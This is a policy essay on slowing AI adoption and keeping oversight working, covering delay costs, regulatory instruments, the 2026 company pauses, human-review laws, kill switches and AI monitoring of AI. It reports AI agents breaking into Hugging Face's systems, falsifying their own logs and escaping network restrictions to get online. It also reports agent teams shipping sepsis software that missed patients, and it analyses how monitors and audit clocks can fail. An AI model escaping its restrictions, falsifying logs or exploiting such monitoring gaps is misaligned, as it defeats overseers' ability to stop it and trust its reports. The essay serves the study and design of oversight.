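Slower adoption can lead to more deaths by delaying medical treatments. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If a treatment would prevent 100,000 deaths a year, a six-month delay means 50,000 more people die. But the harm depends on which uses a rule restricts. A limit on software that ranks job applicants does not delay any medicine, and clinical trials may delay a new drug for longer than any AI rule does.

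Delay also costs income. If AI raised annual growth by 1.8 percentage points, the higher of Acemoglu and Lensman's two assumptions, delaying adoption by a year would leave output about 1.8% lower in every later year. In a $30 trillion economy, that is more than $500 billion a year.

Another problem is that rivals may not slow down. Amodei warns that if American companies slow by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them and endanger national security. A six-month lead would therefore let American companies delay by six months in total, not six months every year. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that voluntary pauses can change the race at all, because governments see AI as a route to military dominance.

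In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when energy, manufacturing and alliances matter too. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that rivals have managed to check on each other before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites.

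The objection that slowing down means losing to foreign competitors is weaker for AI adoption than for AI development. A city that limits robotaxis does not lose its taxi trade to another country, and patients rarely go abroad for a prescription. But a country that restricts AI in software or customer support could lose that work to foreign firms within months. A country can therefore slow adoption in local services on its own, but it needs agreement with other countries where customers can buy from anywhere.

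Lifting a restriction can also cause a sudden jump. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year, because companies buy more hardware, the hardware improves, and better algorithms need less of it. If a two-year ban on large training runs didn't slow any of these trends, developers could train with 100 times as much effective computing power when it ended as when it began. If the ban kept them from spending more on hardware, they could train with about 20 times as much. A ban on adoption has a similar problem. If running costs fell fourfold each year, the banned systems would cost one-sixteenth as much to run after two years. Lifting a restriction in stages, with a check at each one, would spread out the jump.

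### Choosing an instrument

| Instrument | What it slows most | How fast it can change | Whether it works with few workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on automation | Uses that barely save money | Usually once a year | Yes, because the company pays it |
| Staged licences | New products and larger fleets | Days or weeks | Yes, if someone still checks the evidence |
| Sector limits | All use in one industry | Often years, unless the law sets dates in advance | Yes, if inspectors can find hidden use |
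| Limits on computing | The largest training runs | Months, once officials can track chips | Yes, because officials count chips |
| Company pauses | One company's training or releases | Hours or days | Only if someone inside will order one |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the ideal tax equals the expected damage that a company would cause but not pay for. It has to differ between industries, because a single rate delays adoption everywhere without changing which industries go first, and the ones that profit most may be the most dangerous. Their example is disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. Closing the riskiest industries to AI until a set date, while leaving the rest free to adopt it, can correct the order without requiring officials to calculate a precise tax for each industry.

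Staged licences suit harms that appear only in use, because regulators can allow a little use early and respond to what they learn. They work best when a company needs the next approval to grow, as Chinese robotaxi companies do. A licence that a company obtains once and keeps forever mostly slows adoption by the same amount, whatever harms appear later.

Limits on computing are easier to enforce than limits on software, because chips are physical objects. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track high-end chips, partly through location features in the chips, and the tracking records could help enforce a limit. But a fixed limit becomes less strict as algorithms improve. If algorithms need a third as much computing each year to achieve the same result, the limit would have to fall by two-thirds each year to stay equally strict. Like the data-centre moratoria, a limit on total computing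 restricts harmless uses as well as harmful ones.

Staged licences look like the best choice for most uses that could do lasting harm. A tax that fades over time fits jobs where AI is only slightly cheaper than people, and limits on computing make more sense for slowing development than for directing adoption. Companies can pause quickly enough for an emergency, but a pause lasts only as long as the company wants.

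### What companies promised and did in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its own work twice in 2026. The first pause came after AI agents in its tests broke into Hugging Face's systems. Engineers had seen some of the agents' traffic in May but, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The second pause, announced on 18 August, was set at two weeks and covered some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August 2026).

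The second pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. The company explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access. Both pauses concerned training and testing, so customers could keep adopting the models already available to them.

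On 12 September, between the two pauses, the heads of rival companies publicly agreed that AI development should slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed by 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

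Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps: put outside evaluators inside each company, set common limits among companies in democracies, and try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. He does not want to stop training. Earlier calls for a pause made little sense to him because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

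Reactions were mixed. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their statements were a bid to shape regulation in their favour. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting Amodei set the pace when his company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. An agreed speed limit could protect whichever company is ahead, which is a good reason for a government to set it. Amodei himself says some forms of coordination between companies would need government support for legal reasons.

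Anthropic made a more specific commitment on 30 November, when it promised in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, not to use a new frontier model for research on improving later models during the first 14 days after training it. This is in effect a sector limit on adoption, covering one use of AI at one company. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

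Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models would come before AI reached a critical level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, whereas Amodei hoped in September to gain an extra year or two. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months. The actual delay would be shorter than even those totals, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would double their speed, each wait delays them by only half its length.

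These events only partly support the objection that no company can slow alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company that paused could lose its place without making the world any safer, and that investors who have paid for speed will not allow a pause. Yet OpenAI paused alone for 11 days, and Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delay. One morning's share price is weak evidence, and neither company has given up its lead. The evidence suggests that a company can withstand a delay of weeks, but nobody has tested a delay of a year.

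### Whether early rules are easier to win

Workers, voters and insiders may find it easier to win rules on AI now than after automation has weakened their bargaining power. They can offer their cooperation in exchange for a rule, and the rule may last after their cooperation has lost its value.

The labour agreements fit this claim. West Coast dockers bargained before containers had removed most of their work, and they won an income guarantee. Telephone workers struck in 1983, after most calls had become automatic, and won no guarantee of jobs. The comparison is imperfect because the employers and the decades differed. East Coast dockers also won an income guarantee, even though containers had already arrived, because shipping still depended on them. The outcome turned on whether employers still needed the workers, so a group that controls a lasting chokepoint can wait longer to bargain than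 office staff can.

Acting early can be politically harder than acting after an accident, because visible harm creates pressure that forecasts rarely do. Officials suspended Cruise's permits because a car had injured someone, and the September statements followed a serious security failure and a widely read resignation. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on worse terms. But waiting for visible harm is risky, because the first serious accident might be irreversible or might happen when companies and governments no longer need much public cooperation.

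Early rules can also disappear before they matter. Google dropped its weapons pledge, and the European Union postponed its requirements for high-risk AI. Winning a rule early is worth much less if a company or legislature can easily cancel it later.

Lawmakers can help protect an early rule by writing it so that it stays in force if nobody acts. If a ban expires after three years, its supporters have to win again, when they may be weaker. But if a licence allows 100 robotaxis and requires new evidence before the company can add more, the company has to make the case for expansion, and the public keeps its protection even if it has lost the power to demand a new one. A legislature could still repeal the limit, but it would have to do so openly. Bad limits also stay in place, so the law should require officials to decide on each application by a deadline and give reasons for any refusal.

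## How to keep oversight working with fewer people involved

Even when a limit stays in force by default, someone still has to notice when a permitted system does harm. Employees used to do much of this as part of their jobs. A claims clerk who saw an insurer refusing valid claims could tell a manager, complain to a regulator or stop work. If software replaces the clerk, society needs a replacement brake, meaning a new rule or institution that does the job of one automation has weakened.

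A replacement brake has to detect harm without relying on the people who used to report it, and promptly alert someone with the power to stop the system. An outside auditor who checks a random sample of refused claims could find the harm the clerk used to notice. But the audit would not protect claimants if the auditor could report only to the department that bought the software, or if the report took two years.

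Rosenbacke and colleagues make the most developed proposal in *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026). They want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses advanced AI to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who is responsible for letting it go ahead?
- Who outside the organisation checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens if AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it?

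Each answer has to include a person's name, a date, a number that outsiders can check, and a stop that someone has used or tested. A company that has never stopped anything can say so. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea. They list 50 older examples, from football referees to bank supervisors, as illustrations, not as proof that similar arrangements would work for AI.

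### A named person for each decision

To make clear who is responsible, a company would record each important decision in writing before acting on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, who overrode any warnings and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. The company would add the outcome later.

AI agents would need entries too, because an agent can keep following an instruction long after the employee who gave it has left. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. A monitoring system, rather than the agent, would write the log, because OpenAI's test agents falsified their own logs in the incident that came to light in July.

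The expiry date is useful because it stops an agent that everyone has forgotten. But a company with 100,000 agents that expire yearly would have to renew about 400 every working day to keep them all running. Its staff could easily approve the renewals without looking, and the named owners would know little about what their agents did.

Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that the name has no real effect if the record cannot lead to a correction or a penalty. A company might also write down an objection after making its decision, making it look as if the objection had mattered. Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to judge how people made a decision rather than its outcome. Otherwise managers may avoid any decision that could go badly, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients.

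### A supervisor with the power to stop

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access. Rosenbacke and colleagues would go further and give an independent team inside each company the power to stop some actions. The team could block a training run above a set amount of computing, the release of a model above a set level of ability, or the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. The companies would pay for these teams through a common fund, so that no company paid its own supervisor.

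A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a deadline at each step. At two weeks per step, this would take six weeks, which is too long for an emergency, so the proposal also includes a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend.

The supervisor's power would come from a contract, so it would not weaken when the company needed fewer workers. But a company could withdraw from the contract or move its work to a country where the contract did not apply. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that lasting supervision needs a law. Until one is passed, they suggest that the power to stop should take effect only once a set number of companies have signed, so that no company has to slow down alone.

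A company could also call its evaluators supervisors and change nothing else, or define the conditions for a stop so narrowly that they are never met. The best test is who pays the supervisor and who can dismiss them. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars, and Andersen approved its accounts until both firms collapsed. An independent supervisor can fail too. The Swiss financial regulator raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

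OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can halt a release it considers unsafe. In October 2025, regulators in California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI adopt a new business structure, according to Fortune (2025). The committee is only a partial check because it is still part of OpenAI, but those agreements should make it harder for the company to ignore.

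### Two clocks

The power to stop a model does little good if the company has replaced that model before anyone finishes checking it. Even yearly audits, which Illinois will require from 2028, could miss several models. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose scope was set in advance.

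The numbers in this example are invented. AI helps a company build each model faster, but each model takes a month longer to check than the one before. The company starts a new model as soon as it finishes building the last one, and one team checks them in order.

| Model | Months to build | Ready in month | Months to check | Check finished in month | Months from ready to checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
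| 1 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 14 | 5 | 19 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 6 | 25 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 21 | 7 | 32 | 11 |
| 5 | 2 | 23 | 8 | 40 | 17 |

Checking takes longer than building from the third model on. By the time the team finishes checking the third model, the company has built two newer ones.

The published times for the fifth model would include two months of building and eight of checking, but not the nine months it spent waiting for the checking team to become free. Companies should publish the waiting time as well. A separate team for each model would remove the queue, but the result would still arrive eight months after the fifth model was ready.

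Rosenbacke and colleagues worry more about "review debt", which builds up when a company moves on before it has dealt with important questions about the previous model, than about checking becoming slower than building. They do not treat that slowdown as a danger line, because the length of a review does not determine its quality. They would therefore have each company state in advance what it must finish checking before it takes the next step.

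Under a strict rule of this kind, the company in the example would have to complete each review before it started the next model, so its fifth model would be ready in month 45 instead of month 23. Few companies would accept that delay unless their rivals did too.

Companies could make the clocks look better by starting the building clock late or by leaving the hardest questions out of the review. A team could also finish on time without understanding the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the supervisor to keep both clocks and the original timestamps, but the company would have to keep them until a supervisor exists.

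### Laws that require a person to decide

Hospitals, insurers and employers also make decisions with AI, and many US states have passed or proposed laws that require a human in the process. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) sorts these laws into four kinds. The examples below are current as of August 2026, and the last column lists possible ways each kind could fail.

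| What the law requires | Example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Some human review | Virginia's HB 1642, a 2025 law on criminal-justice decisions | Someone glances at the AI's answer |
| A worker who can overrule the AI | The federal Right to Override Act, a 2025 bill on healthcare | Managers give workers too little time to disagree |
| A worker who gathers separate evidence | California's SB 947, a 2026 bill on hiring, firing and promotion | The worker looks only for evidence that supports the AI |
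| A person who does the task | Illinois's SB 3702, a 2026 bill on nursing | A nurse signs an assessment that software drafted |

Some weaker bills excuse a business from disclosing that it used AI if a person has reviewed the result. Khan points out that even a cursory review could then be enough to avoid disclosure. Other bills are meant to protect the reviewer's judgement. An earlier version of California's SB 1011, which covers critical infrastructure, would have banned performance targets that might pressure workers into accepting an AI's recommendation.

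A legal requirement can give workers back some of the power that automation takes away. Washington passed a law in 2026 that requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. However good its software, an insurer there cannot legally automate the whole process, so its physicians can still hold up denials by refusing to review them. But a legislature can repeal such a requirement, and a state can waive one, as Utah did for prescriptions.

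### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

A person can meet a review requirement without really reviewing anything. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. At 1.2 seconds each, the reviews would take about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes each, they would take 50,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than 140 doctors over the two months. If a law requires review but does not say how thorough it must be, an insurer can comply at very little cost.

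Even careful reviewers may trust a wrong answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

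As AI improves, its remaining mistakes may become harder to catch, because people tend to miss things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

Some reviewers catch software errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a US child-welfare hotline where a fault had made software show some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, which probably helped them spot the incorrect scores.

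Requiring a human works as a brake when that person has enough time, information that does not come from the AI, and the power to refuse without punishment. Otherwise the company mostly gains someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. California's AB 2575 would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. That is fair to a nurse who had no time to check the AI's output, but injured patients would then need a legal claim against the hospital or the developer.

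### Automatic stops on stock exchanges

Some systems act too fast for anyone to review each decision. Stock exchanges have dealt with this since the crash of 1987 by halting trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Regulators agreed on these levels in advance, so nobody has to choose them during a panic.

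China started a similar system in January 2016 and withdrew it within days. A 5% move in its main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The market reached both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when it closed less than half an hour after opening.

Fortune (2016) reports that China's regulator denied that the rule was the main cause of the slump but concluded that it had done more harm than good. Analysts thought the limits were too low and too close together. After a 5% fall, investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day, so they had a reason to sell immediately.

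Later studies disagree on whether the limits sped up selling in this way. Kim, Suardi and Zhao found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts did not stabilise the market and added to its volatility.

An automatic limit on AI could cause a similar rush. Suppose a law bans new installations of a hospital AI system once it has caused 50 serious errors. After 45 errors, any hospital that still wants the system has a reason to install it before the ban, so more patients depend on it as the evidence against it grows. The law could instead slow installations gradually from the tenth error, or the ban could also stop hospitals from using any system installed after the tenth error.

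An automatic stop also needs a fallback. Investors can usually wait until the next day to sell their shares, but emergency patients cannot wait for a hospital's software to restart. The hospital would have to keep enough trained staff to manage without the software.

### How quickly OpenAI can stop a model

OpenAI's central halt system, Control Room, can automatically stop AI research jobs. Whenever a job asks a model for more output, the system checks whether the job still has permission to run. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model being trained and can pause the job themselves, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the jobs it covers also lose permission, so a model would gain nothing by disabling it.

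Output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. The time before that decision can be much longer. On 20 September, before OpenAI announced the system, a research agent found a gap in its network restrictions and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert followed about 12 minutes later and an employee acknowledged it within three minutes. The automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

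If the employee had been able to use a working 35-second stop immediately, the agent would have been online for less than 16 minutes. Nearly all of that time would have been spent noticing the problem. A faster stop would have helped even less with the Hugging Face break-in, because engineers took about two months to understand the early signs. Stopping a model's output also doesn't undo what the model has already done.

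OpenAI itself controls the switch. A bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's rival bill would leave that decision with the companies. Lieu and Moran's bill would therefore provide more outside authority, but experts doubt that a switch is enough. Stan notes that large models run in data centres around the world, and that a company may not control all of them.

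### Using AI to watch AI

With fewer people involved, AI will have to detect more of the problems. In OpenAI's expanded monitoring, software flags suspicious activity and passes it to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model output it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

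Adding more AI agents does not guarantee that any of them will take responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers. Both had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The safety and cost targets conflicted, so the agents had to choose between them.

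Software built by teams of Anthropic's Mythos Preview agents had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than software built by a single agent. The teams were less likely to test the finished system, and less likely to fix it when they found that it missed patients with sepsis.

Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did giving them a group chat. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the system, worked better, although the effect varied between models. On average, teams with a safety lead detected about 26 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than ordinary teams. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to about 32 points.

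These results support the idea of giving one named party responsibility for the whole system. But an AI agent acting as safety lead has no job or licence to lose, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether accountability makes people more careful. The size of the problem also depended on the task. When building a news recommender, teams of Mythos Preview agents scored only three points below a single agent on safety. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

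All the agents in each team ran on the same model, and the study did not test whether a watcher tends to miss the same faults as the agents it watches. This could be a serious weakness. Suppose two monitors each miss 5% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, about 25 in 10,000 will get past both. If they are copies of one model and miss the same actions, 500 will. Rosenbacke and colleagues likewise compare one model's check on another to the word of a single witness.

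A company can reduce this risk by using a monitor from another developer, although models trained on similar data may still share some faults. People should also examine a random sample of cases where the monitor found nothing wrong, because its alerts reveal only the faults it can recognise. These reviewers should have separate managers and a separate budget, as NASA requires for the teams that check software that astronauts' lives depend on.

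Random checks need far fewer people than reviewing every case, because the sample does not have to grow with the number of cases. A sample of about 3,000 would probably reveal a fault that affects one in 1,000 of Utah's prescriptions, and the same sample size would be enough for a system that handles 100 million cases. At ten minutes per case, one person could review the sample in about three months. Reviewers still have to be able to recognise the fault, so the organisation needs to keep some people who can do the work without AI.
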